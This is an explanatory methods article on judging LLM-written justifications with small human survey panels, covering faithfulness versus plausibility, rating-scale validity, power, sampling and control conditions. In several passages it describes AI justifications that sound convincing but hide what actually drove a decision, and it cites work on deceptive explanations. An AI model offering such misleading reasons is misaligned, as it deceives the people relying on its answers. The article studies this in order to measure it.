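# Evaluating LLM-generated justifications with small human survey panels: what such studies can and cannot establish

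## What a survey of model justifications is asked to show

A justification is the text that a language model shows a user as its reasons for an answer or decision. It can be one sentence under a yes-or-no verdict or a page of worked steps. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) counts only text the user sees, which excludes a model's hidden reasoning. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) says that a justification "explains why a decision is good", which it can do without accurately describing how the model reached that decision.

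Long before language models, the builders of early expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, had them give reasons by putting those rules into words for the user. That proved inadequate, so the builders turned to arguments for the particular decision. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of this literature, reports that researchers argued such arguments led to better adoption, but it also warns that a justification can end up serving persuasion. According to the review, whether a text explains anything depends on what the reader already knows, the situation and what the reader is trying to do. A developer therefore cannot tell whether a justification explains anything by studying the text alone, which is a good reason to show it to people.

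The usual method is a rating survey. A developer shows a panel (the people whose ratings, choices or verdicts the study collects) a set of items, each containing a question or case and the model's answer and justification. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people with a software background marked model-written explanations of program failures as pass or fail. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), 48 native English speakers scored models' explanations of their own answers. A "small" panel here means roughly 5 to 50 people, which is large by the field's standards. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 language-technology papers in which people judged longer generated texts; among the papers that gave the number of judges, the median was three.

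Many researchers never test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could identify only 128, or 0.7%, that included such a test. Keyword searches miss some papers, but even if this one found only a tenth of the papers with tests, the share would be 7%. Some of the tests only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no.

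### An invented panel

The discussion below uses one invented example throughout. A company uses a language model to decide whether employees' expense claims meet a written rule, and shows a justification with every decision. The developer has two versions of the system, A and B, and recruits 24 people to compare them, balancing the group by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person reads ten claims with the justifications from both versions, rates every justification from 1 to 5, and then states an overall preference. The study produces 480 ratings and 24 overall preferences, 18 for A and 6 for B.

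Developers run surveys much like this one. In *Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations* (2025), 128 people rated the quality of model-written texts about the conditions of a tax refund process.

### Perceived quality, faithfulness and error verifiability

Perceived quality is what people say about a justification, for example that it is clear, convincing or satisfying. Researchers break it into different measures. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), 234 people scored explanations from 1 to 5 on six measures, including satisfaction, persuasiveness, transparency and perceived understanding. A high transparency score in such a study shows that readers felt they could see how the system worked, but not whether they actually could.

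Faithfulness is how accurately a justification reports what led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and criticize researchers for often conflating the two. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible explanation, and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

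Error verifiability, a term from Zhu and colleagues, is how well a justification lets a reader tell whether the model's answer is right.

A text can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose, still in the invented company, that the rule covers meals up to £40 if the employee attaches an itemised receipt. Somebody claims £38 for a dinner and attaches only a card slip. The system approves the claim, which is a mistake, and what in fact tipped the decision was the claim's resemblance to earlier approved claims from the same department. Here are three texts that could appear under the approval:

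- "The dinner cost £38, comfortably within the £40 limit, and the claim is properly documented. It therefore meets the rule." Most readers would rate this well. It hides the missing receipt and leaves out the resemblance, so it has perceived quality and nothing else.
- "Similarity to approved claims, dept 12: 0.83. Cut-off 0.80. Approve." This is faithful. Few people would like it, and it gives a reader no means of telling whether the dinner meets the rule.
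- "38 under 40 ok. Attachment = card slip, no items. Rule wants itemised receipt. Approve." The text is ugly, it contradicts itself, and it omits what drove the decision. But a careful reader can see at once that the approval is wrong.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current language models favour plausibility over faithfulness, and suggests that training on human feedback, which steers a model towards outputs people prefer, could make its justifications less faithful. If so, a preference survey measures plausibility, which training has already increased.

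### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the ways of evaluating explanations into three kinds, a scheme researchers still use.

Application-grounded evaluation is a slow and expensive method that tests a system with real users on real tasks. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, or pupils use a homework-hint program and then sit a test, and the researcher examines the diagnoses or the marks. Doshi-Velez and Kim say the study should also include human-written explanations as a baseline, since a machine's explanation may help users, but less than a colleague's would.

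Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change in a case for the system to decide differently. They might also use explanations to predict the system's decision, whether or not it is right, which is called forward simulation.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. The researcher computes a score, such as how few input features a model relies on, and treats it as a stand-in for the quality of the explanation. This makes most sense once earlier studies with people have shown that the score tracks something people need.

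The invented panel does a simplified task, and the overall vote between A and B is about the simplest on the list. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe this kind of forced choice as a quantified version of a basic test of face validity (whether a thing looks right to people). Their general rule is that "the evaluation should match the claimed contribution", so whether the vote is a suitable test depends on what the developer uses it to claim.

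### Five claims and the evidence for each

From "18 of 24 preferred A" a developer may want to conclude any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. These people liked these texts.
2. People of this kind would like such texts.
3. The texts help them decide better.
4. The texts report how the system reached its answer.
5. The system deserves trust in use.

The claims are ordered by how much evidence a developer needs to support them. Establishing a later claim does not establish the earlier ones, since a clumsily written text can still help its readers. A text can also be helpful but unfaithful.

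The panel's answers are enough, without statistical analysis, to show that these particular members liked these particular texts, provided that they understood the questions and read what they rated.

A developer who says that people of this kind would like such texts is generalising twice, from 24 people to some population and from ten expense claims to all the claims the system will handle. The developer has to name the population and show how the panel represents it. Balancing the panel by age, gender and ethnicity helps a little, but the readers who matter are the employees who file expenses and the staff who check them, and a balanced panel may contain neither. Real studies have the same problem. *Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations* recruited first from the partners and pilot participants of an EU project and then through their networks, and 93% of the participants rated their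 own digital literacy at 5 or higher on a 7-point scale.

Even in a well-drawn panel, chance decides which 24 people take part, and a 95% interval expresses how much that could affect the result. For 18 out of 24, which is 75%, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives an interval from about 55% to 88%. If the developer repeated the survey many times with fresh panels and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true share of the population that prefers A. It does not follow that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a finished interval either contains the true value or misses it, and that the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct, usually including random sampling. A systematic review,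 *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value. The interval for the invented panel also leaves out the uncertainty from using only ten claims.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the hypothetical developer had decided beforehand to announce a preference only if at least 18 of the 24 people chose the same version. If everyone chose at random, this would happen about 2% of the time, so false announcements would be rare. But the rule would often miss real preferences. If 65% of the population preferred A, the panel would reach 18 votes for A only about 21% of the time. If 75% preferred A, it would do so 61% of the time. A panel of this size that shows no clear winner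 is therefore poor evidence that people like the two versions equally. Researchers should calculate power before recruiting participants, yet Mei and colleagues found no paper among their 284 that had used a power calculation to set its sample size.

To test whether justifications help people decide better, a study has to record their decisions. Panel members must judge cases to which the developer knows the right answer, including some that the system got wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a model is right on 90% of questions, a person who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, even without reading the justifications. On the other 10%, that person shows overreliance, which means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. The study also needs a comparison group that sees a different justification or none, and it should assign people to groups at random. Otherwise,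 as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) stresses, a difference between the groups may come from the people in them.

Readers' preferences are an unreliable substitute for this evidence. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people one model's reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some of the texts. The most popular format overall, with 26% of the votes, was a plan followed by its execution.

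| | Favourite format (plan first) | Plain step-by-step text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of overall votes | 26% | 22% |
| Planted errors that readers located | 57.1% | 95.5% |
| False alarms on sound texts | 19.2% | 7.7% |

The votes split 13 to 11, which is hardly a preference. The gap in locating errors is much wider, but each person judged each format only once in that part of the study, so every percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgements. The same people's ratings did better than their votes, since plain text also had the highest average score for ease of understanding. A developer who collects both ratings and votes, as in the invented example, should not expect them to agree.

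No survey of readers can establish that a justification reports how the model reached its answer because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Users' good results on a task do not establish this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

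*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in real people. Two hundred participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves, using highlighted regions whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern as the one the AI used. Participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. These results are exploratory and may not apply to written reasons. If they do, ratings indicate understanding only when the explanation is correct, which a panel cannot know. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from experiments on the model, such as changing a detail of the input and checking whether the decision changes as the text implies. Even these experiments are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that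 researchers cannot observe the decision process itself and use proxies, each with its own assumptions, so their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

Whether the system deserves trust in use depends on its decisions and what the company does with them, and the justifications are only part of that. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) divides the work sensibly. An employee whose claim the system refuses has to spot the error to contest it, but nobody can reasonably expect them to assess the model's reliability, which takes statistical and computational expertise. That job falls to the developers and to whoever has authority over the decisions.

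*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "validity case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each important claim. The provider supplies evidence of what the system can do and where it fails, and the organisation that deploys it must justify using it in its own setting. An average score may not be used to hide a serious weakness on one point behind strong evidence on another. The invented company's validity case would need three things that the 18 votes for A do not provide: the error rate on its own expense claims, a check on whether some groups of staff get more wrongful refusals than others, and an account of what happens after a wrongful refusal.

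## Choosing the task and writing the questions

The developer in the invented example collected ratings and votes, which are the easiest answers to get from a panel. The same 24 people could have been asked to predict the system's decisions, or to say whether each decision was right. Each of these tasks supports different claims and tends to go wrong in different ways.

| Task | What a good result means | Usual fault |
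|---|---|---|
| Rate a justification | Readers have a good impression of it | One overall impression colours every answer |
| Choose between two justifications | Readers like one more than the other | The better-written text wins even if it is wrong |
| Predict the system's decision | Readers can anticipate what the system will do | Readers give their own opinion, or repeat the system's last answer |
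| Say whether the answer is right | Readers can tell right answers from wrong ones | Nearly all the answers are right, so accepting everything scores well |

Choosing between two texts is quick, and people do not have to agree on what a 4 out of 5 means. In *Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026), 17 people each compared 12 pairs of explanations. Developers had written one text in each pair alone and the other with help from a language-model tool. Readers were more satisfied with the tool-assisted texts. This result is useful if the content is sound, but the paper also cites earlier research in which language models' answers to programming questions often contained errors and users sometimes preferred them anyway because they were well written. A choice also does not show how good the preferred text is, because readers can prefer one text to another when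 neither is useful.

Asking participants whether an answer is right is the most direct test of error verifiability. Results from such tasks are mixed. In the earlier work that Baer and colleagues review, explanations sometimes made people accept AI decisions whether or not they were correct, and sometimes reduced overreliance.

### Predicting the system's decision

In forward simulation, the researcher has to hide the decision people are predicting. Baer and colleagues hid it in their experiment with highlighted curves, which tested whether more accurate explanations improve understanding.

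All 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Each curve was a random wiggle with one peak or dip added at a random place. The simulated AI put the curve in class A if the added feature was a peak and in class B if it was a dip. The random wiggle had peaks and dips of about the same size, so the added one was hard to pick out by eye. Colour highlighted the part of the curve that the AI had supposedly used. For one group, the highlighting was on the right region. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added feature. Even perfect highlighting showed only where to look, so participants still had to work out that peaks meant A and dips meant B.

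Everyone practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's decision after each prediction, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an average score of .500.

| Correctness of the highlighting | Mean share of correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | 2 of 48 |

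Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. They hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and a non-inferiority test with a margin fixed in advance ruled out a further loss of more than ten percentage points. Predictions were 6.6 points worse at 85% than at 100%, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so that comparison was inconclusive.

The averages don't show that the group with fully correct highlighting was split. Of its 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while others did little better than guessing. When the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15. Only 12 of the 23 could say what the rule was; nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. People can learn to predict a system without being able to explain how it works.

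The experiment used highlighted regions instead of text as explanations, and its AI was never wrong. Every participant also received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether poor highlighting misled people or merely failed to help them.

Unlike the highlighting, written justifications usually give the decision away. For example, the text from the invented company that ends "It therefore meets the rule" reveals an approval, so predicting that decision shows only that someone has read the text. Counterfactual simulation, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes from forward simulation, avoids this problem. People see the original case with its decision and explanation, and then predict what the system would do if the case were different.

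The invented company's justification omitted the deciding factor, which was the £38 dinner's resemblance to earlier approved claims from the same department. Suppose the developer asks a reader what would happen if the same dinner came from another department. A reader who believes the justification will predict another approval. If the developer then runs the altered claim and the system refuses it, the developer learns from the wrong prediction that the justification left something out, which no rating would have revealed.

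Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a study of this kind with people and with language models standing in for them. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer given by a "robot" (GPT-4), and a follow-up question that altered the original. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, with or without its explanation of the first answer. The study used 50 original questions with seven follow-ups each. People predicted more accurately when they had the explanations.

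Two details of the design are worth copying. The instructions told participants to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own. Without that instruction, a knowledgeable person can predict a mostly accurate model simply by answering the questions. The researchers also looked for anchoring, in which the predictor repeats the original answer without considering what has changed. A developer can discourage this by choosing follow-ups that change the system's decision about half the time. The choice of follow-ups also affects how useful explanations appear. When Hong and Roth added background facts to the questions, the stronger of their two language-model predictors was already right 62.7% of the time without explanations. That left less room for improvement, so the same explanations could have looked more useful with different follow-ups.

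*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gave its human predictors stricter instructions. They had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant to the new question, and could use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. This tests what the text implies more directly, but is less representative of how an employee would read it.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports an experiment in which five language models tried to predict two other models' behaviour. The predictors did no better with the models' ordinary explanations than with the conversation alone. Explanations written after extra training helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. No people took part, but a developer should not assume that a detailed justification makes a system easier to predict.

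### What ratings measure

Baer and colleagues also had their participants rate the explanations. With fully correct highlighting, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The share was still 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55% correctness, although these groups predicted the AI's decisions barely better than chance.

Across the whole study, the five ratings correlated strongly with one another, at .65 to .83, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Their correlations with prediction accuracy were .24 or less. These correlations were between .28 and .43 in the group with fully correct explanations, and most were near zero in the other groups.

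Part of this pattern arises because people in two of the groups had hardly any real difference in skill for the ratings to reflect. If everyone in a group guessed on 20 curves, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about .11, and the 70% and 55% groups had standard deviations of .131 and .125. The 85% group is more informative because its scores varied more, with a standard deviation of .179, yet most of the ratings were still unrelated to them. With about 50 people in each group, all these correlations are imprecise. For example, a correlation of .28 has a 95% interval from about 0 to .5. The correlations are a reason to distrust ratings as evidence of understanding, but they do not show exactly when ratings fail.

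The statements came from the widely used Explanation Satisfaction Scale. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) prints a version with eight statements, such as "The explanations of how the trained model works are satisfactory to me". People rate each one on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues created the scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They drafted nine statements from the psychological literature, and 35 practitioners at a meeting of explainable AI researchers marked each one as essential, useful or unnecessary. Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" together with "essential", and dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, that many people found confusing. The average agreement score was .60 among computer scientists, but among participants with doctorates it was .43, below the critical value of .50 that the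 paper cites.

Then eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at the institute where Hoffman works, used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The researchers had written the bad explanations themselves, making them sparse and partly false. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

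Hoffman and colleagues concluded from this that the scale was valid. Baer and colleagues say that it "has not been psychometrically validated", which is a fairer description. The panel of eight could nearly tell a good explanation from a deliberately bad one, which is a start, but this does not show that the scale can separate two competent texts or that ordinary users understand the statements as the researchers do.

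### What validating a scale involves

To validate a scale, researchers gather evidence that its statements measure what they are supposed to measure. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) did this in *Perceived System Predictability* for a scale that measures the feeling of being able to predict a system.

The researchers began by asking 40 people, in two groups, what it meant to understand an AI system or to feel able to predict one. They wrote 60 statements based on the answers and on theories of uncertainty. Six experts rated these for relevance and clarity, and the researchers threw out 21. Next, 25 people from the intended population rated the remaining statements, put each one into their own words and explained how they had chosen their answer. This exposed ambiguous wording, and the researchers cut the list to 12.

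Another 200 people then rated the 12 statements after seeing one of five made-up systems, some consistent and some erratic. The consistent systems generally scored higher, as they should if the scale works, but the scale clearly separated only six of the ten pairs. The researchers cut the list to six statements and used factor analysis, a method for checking whether answers group together as the theory predicts. Finally, 200 more people used the scale to rate a real program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers compared the scale with existing measures of trust and with people's actual predictions.

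The validated scale still measured only how able people felt to predict the program. They felt more able when the important words in a review were coloured than when a bar chart showed the same information, but the format had no detectable effect on their predictions. Adding randomness to the program made predictions worse and left the feeling unchanged. The simple correlation between feeling and accuracy was .05, though a more flexible statistical model found a modest link. Developers can use a validated scale to report what people felt with more confidence, but they still need a task to support claims about what people can do.

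A company is unlikely to recruit several hundred people to validate the questions for one small survey. It can use an existing validated scale if one fits, but it has to keep the wording unchanged. *Challenges in Survey Research* (2019) warns that changing any aspect of the statements will probably invalidate the scale, and its researchers also kept the original instructions and order. Changing the Explanation Satisfaction Scale does less harm. Two of its common statements, on how to use the system and how accurate it is, make little sense for a single expense decision. Baer and colleagues left out two such statements that did not apply to their task and reported the other five individually. This is sensible as long as nobody describes the result as a validated score.

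Some researchers check their questions with data from the main study. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) did this for clarity, choice satisfaction and other ratings, and every measure with at least two questions passed the conventional thresholds. Usability had only one question, so there was no second question to compare it with. In a panel of 24 people, such statistics would be too unstable to rely on.

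### One impression under several names

Surveys often contain separate questions about qualities such as clarity, plausibility and completeness, but respondents tend to answer them all similarly. The answers therefore may not show a developer which of these qualities a justification lacks.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations from 167 people for *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to a case that would flip the model's decision, such as the features of a poisonous mushroom that would have to differ for the model to call it edible. Each person rated 12 explanations by answering five questions on a four-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". The questions were whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and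 satisfying, and whether the model's predicted class was accurate.

Cronbach's alpha for the five questions was .88. This statistic shows how far people's answers to a set of questions rise and fall together. For *k* questions the formula is

alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the separate questions / variance of the total score)

Alpha is 0 when the answers are unrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the separate variances. It approaches 1 when the answers move together, which makes the totals spread out much further. With five questions that vary equally, an alpha of .88 corresponds to an average correlation of about .59 between pairs of questions.

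A high alpha suggests that the questions can be combined into one dependable score. It does not prove that they measure a single thing, because alpha also rises with the number of questions. Ten questions with an average correlation of only .42 would have an alpha of .88.

Principal component analysis gives more direct evidence. It finds the weighted combination of the answers that accounts for the most variance, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first combination would account for about 20% of the variance if the five questions were unrelated, and all of it if their answers always matched. Liedeker and colleagues found 74.1%, which made it reasonable to average the five answers into one quality score, as they did.

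The question about the model's accuracy concerns the decision, while the other four concern the explanation, yet responses to all five grouped together. If a developer asks a panel whether the answers are accurate, high ratings may only show again that people liked the texts.

The study compared the ratings with seven automatic measures, such as how many features an explanation changes. Only one correlated significantly with overall quality, at .31, so the measures could not replace human ratings. People preferred explanations with fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but some of the more wide-ranging explanations did better for a data set on obesity.

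Ratings of different qualities were even more strongly correlated in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026). In that study, 166 people compared two ways of explaining why an AI had flagged a product review as fake: a short written list of reasons and a copy of the review with words highlighted. The estimated correlation between satisfaction and understandability was about .99. Trust, decision support and persuasiveness correlated almost as strongly with these two and with each other. The paper mentions the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every specific judgement.

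Only mental effort differed from the rest, with correlations of .21 to .35. Some of the gap could come from people who ticked the same side throughout, because agreeing with the mental effort statements ("It was more mentally demanding") was a criticism, while agreeing with the others was praise.

The written reasons won on all six qualities, but given the correlations, this is closer to two findings than to six. The researchers had also prompted the language model to write a "convincing, trustworthy" explanation before measuring persuasiveness and trust. The result shows that the model could follow the instruction, but not that the reasons deserved the trust, and the study did not test whether they were faithful.

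Experts can sometimes judge different qualities of an explanation separately. In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) surveyed 27 software professionals about GPT-4.1's explanations of why a small change in a program's input led to a different result. The overall averages for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness were 3.7, 3.8, 3.7 and 3.7 out of 5, which again looks like a single general impression. But one explanation that contained something the model had made up received a median rating of 3 for correctness and only 2 for usefulness. These readers knew the subject and could check the text against the example in front of them.

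### Ratings follow expectations

People also have opinions of a system before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to use one of six language models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person first read a page introducing the model. The page described the assigned model for a third of them, a better model for another third, and a worse one for the rest. Everyone then worked with their assigned model on an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms.

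Before using the model, people who expected a better one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the work varied with the model's actual capability, and the description had no significant effect on it.

The researchers then found that the change in people's impressions was predicted by whether the model had met their expectations, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 for the two impression measures. (A coefficient of 1 would mean that a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor went with a rise of one standard deviation in the impression.) People's growing confidence in working with the model also predicted the change, but performance on the tasks did not, with coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11.

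This second analysis is weaker than it looks. Another language model, GPT-5, scored the work, and its scores correlated at only about .30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Such a noisy measure of performance could easily hide a real link. "It met my expectations" is also an opinion about the model, so it is unsurprising that it predicts another one. The evidence for an effect of the description itself is stronger because the researchers assigned the description at random. Their participants used a chatbot rather than reading justifications, but a reader who believes that version A is the upgrade has the same reason to rate it generously.

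Warning participants not to expect much from an AI may not stop their expectations from affecting the results. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants who believed that an AI was helping them responded faster and did better at a task, even though the AI was fake. Telling them to expect poor performance did not remove the effect. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring expectations so that the analysis can account for them.

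### Designing the comparison

For the invented company, this means removing version names, release notes and any layout differences that could reveal the version. It also means recruiting people who have not heard colleagues discuss the upgrade, and keeping whoever runs the sessions from knowing which text is which.

Researchers must also decide whether to hide that an AI wrote the justifications. Akbarova and colleagues, who were studying how good the texts were, hid it because earlier research had found that disclosure can lower ratings, and they told the interviewees afterwards. Employees of the invented company already know that a system decides their claims, so the survey should state this, in the same words for both versions.

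Researchers also need to vary the order of the items. Akbarova and colleagues showed everyone the same four programs in the same order, in a survey that took 65 minutes on average. Ratings of usefulness fell from 4.0 for the first program to 3.5 for the last. The later explanations may have been worse, or people may have been tired, and the fixed order makes it impossible to tell which. Morabito and colleagues had the same problem, because the largest effects of their descriptions came in the task that everybody did last. A computer can easily shuffle the items for each person. When two texts appear side by side, it should also shuffle which one is on the left.

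Length and tone are harder to control. If version A's explanations are 80 words long and warm, and version B's are 25 words long and dry, people may prefer A for its length or tone rather than its reasons. Akbarova and colleagues limited every explanation to 150 characters, and the invented developer could set one word limit and one template for both versions. But if version B is meant to be brief, matching the lengths removes the difference being tested. The developer should then keep B as it is and add a shortened version of A. The developer should also use claims on which both versions reached the same decision, because otherwise people may vote for the better decision regardless of the explanation.

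Some of the decisions shown to participants must be wrong. The made-up explanation in Akbarova and colleagues' survey was an accident, but it provides the best evidence that the participants were checking what they read. A developer should include such cases deliberately, with a few in which the decision is right but the justification gives a false reason for it.

Finally, the panel needs something to compare the justifications with. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) notes that many studies include a condition without explanations. Such a condition can reveal harm that comparing two texts would miss. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, and found that full explanations reduced trust in the system compared with giving none. People trusted the system more when the explanation said why the agent had done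 one thing instead of another, but they did not consistently prefer such explanations.

The opposite result, in which every explanation raises trust, needs a further control. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of software that suggests which settings to try next, explanations as rules, pictures and text all raised trust above the baseline. With a result like this, people may be responding to the mere presence of an explanation, and its content may matter little. An empty justification, which looks like a reason but gives none, can test this. An example is "The system compared this claim with the expense rule and reached the decision shown above." Psychologists call this "placebic" information, after a 1978 paper by Ellen Langer and colleagues that *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) cites. If version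 A earns no more trust than the empty sentence, people are not responding to its reasons.

Even a panel of 24 can accommodate these controls if each person sees every condition on different claims. Suppose the invented developer prepares 12 claims in four sets of three, with one wrong decision in each set, and prints four booklets for six people each:

| Booklet | Claims 1–3 | Claims 4–6 | Claims 7–9 | Claims 10–12 |
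|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version A | Version B | Empty text | No text |
| 2 | Version B | Empty text | No text | Version A |
| 3 | Empty text | No text | Version A | Version B |
| 4 | No text | Version A | Version B | Empty text |

No participant sees the same claim twice, so answers can't carry over from one condition to another. Each condition collects 72 judgements, 24 of them on wrong decisions, and an easy claim benefits all four conditions equally. The drawback is that participants no longer see versions A and B side by side. If the developer still wants them to vote between the two, they can do so at the end, on new claims.

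### Repairing a question

Here is a question from the invented survey as the developer first wrote it:

> How clearly and accurately does our improved assistant explain why it made the right decision? (1 = poor, 5 = excellent)

Somebody who finds the text clear but inaccurate cannot answer the question. The word "improved" sets people's expectations, and "the right decision" discourages them from looking for mistakes. The question also requires a judgement of faithfulness, which no panel member can make. The developer could not use it in every condition, because it makes no sense for a claim with no justification.

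Splitting it into "How clear?" and "How accurate?" would fix only the first of these faults. A better repair starts from what the developer wants to know and uses a different task for each part:

1. "Going by the rule and the documents shown, does this claim qualify?" (Yes / No / I can't tell)
2. "I could follow the reasons given for this decision." (Strongly disagree / Disagree / Neither agree nor disagree / Agree / Strongly agree)
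3. "Suppose the same claim had come from another department. What would the system decide?" (Approve / Refuse) "Please say what you expect the system to do, even if you think it would be wrong."

The first question works in all four conditions, and the developer can mark the answers. It comes before the rating because someone who has just praised the reasons may be reluctant to reject the decision. The second covers only the reader's own experience, and the developer leaves it out where there is no text. The third measures prediction, and the developer should change a different detail in each claim so that people do not learn to look only at the department. The developer no longer asks the panel whether the justification reports the system's real reasons.

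Before the survey goes out, four or five people from the finance team should answer the questions and restate each one in their own words, as in Schuff and colleagues' interviews. In those interviews, some people who described themselves as neutral picked 5 on a seven-point scale, where the middle is 4, so the researchers labeled every point.

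## Choosing the people and checking who answered

A study should draw its panel from the people its conclusion is about. If the invented developer wants to report that employees can follow version A's reasons, the population is everyone who files expense claims. If the conclusion is that version A helps people spot a wrongful refusal, the population is employees whose claims the system has refused, since few people study the reasons for an approval. A conclusion about the finance team's checking may concern only a dozen people, and the developer can ask all of them. Four or five people from finance can show whether a question makes sense, but they should not form the panel unless the conclusion is about finance staff.

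### Varied, matched and random samples

A varied sample contains people who differ in ways that could affect their answers. The developer might include warehouse staff, salespeople who travel every week, new starters and people who read English as a second language. The sample doesn't have to match each group's share of the company's workforce.

A quota-matched sample has the same proportions as the population on a few chosen characteristics. The invented panel has six members over 60, which would match a workforce in which a quarter of people are that old. But the recruiter fills each quota with whoever is willing, and willing people may differ from the rest in ways the quotas don't cover.

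Researchers often call samples of paid online participants representative. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) calls its sample of 3,242 Americans "nationally representative". They were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and roughly matched the US population on gender, age and ethnicity. But the survey asked how much they used and trusted AI, and people who earn money online may well use AI more than others of the same age and sex.

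In a random sample, the researcher selects people at random to invite, and everyone in the population has a known probability of being invited. This is expensive for a whole country but easy for the invented company, which can have a computer pick names from its list of everyone who has filed a claim. Some people will decline, so the developer should report how many invitations went out, because getting 24 people from 30 invitations is much better than getting 24 from 300.

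A random panel can still differ from the workforce. If a quarter of employees are over 60, a random panel of 24 will include three or fewer of them about 12% of the time. But with random selection, chance is the only reason for the difference, and the 95% interval for the 18 votes out of 24 depends on this. For a panel of volunteers, that interval understates the uncertainty by an amount nobody can calculate. The developer can also combine the methods by drawing names at random within each age band or department.

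### What variety adds to a small panel

A varied panel notices more kinds of problem. If one employee in ten would raise a particular objection, a random panel of 24 has a 92% chance of including at least one such person. Objections specific to a small group are easier to miss. Suppose warehouse staff make up 5% of the workforce, and half of them would point out that the only food van near the warehouse never gives itemised receipts. A random panel of 24 has only a 46% chance of including someone who would raise this. If the developer deliberately recruits four warehouse staff, the chance rises to 94%.

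However, warehouse staff now make up 17% of the panel instead of 5%, so the panel's average no longer represents the workforce. That is acceptable if the developer is looking for problems, but not if they want to publish a percentage.

*That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of online comments about celebrities in public controversies, deliberately recruited a varied group of 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers who were interested in the subject. It reports that the group was not demographically balanced.

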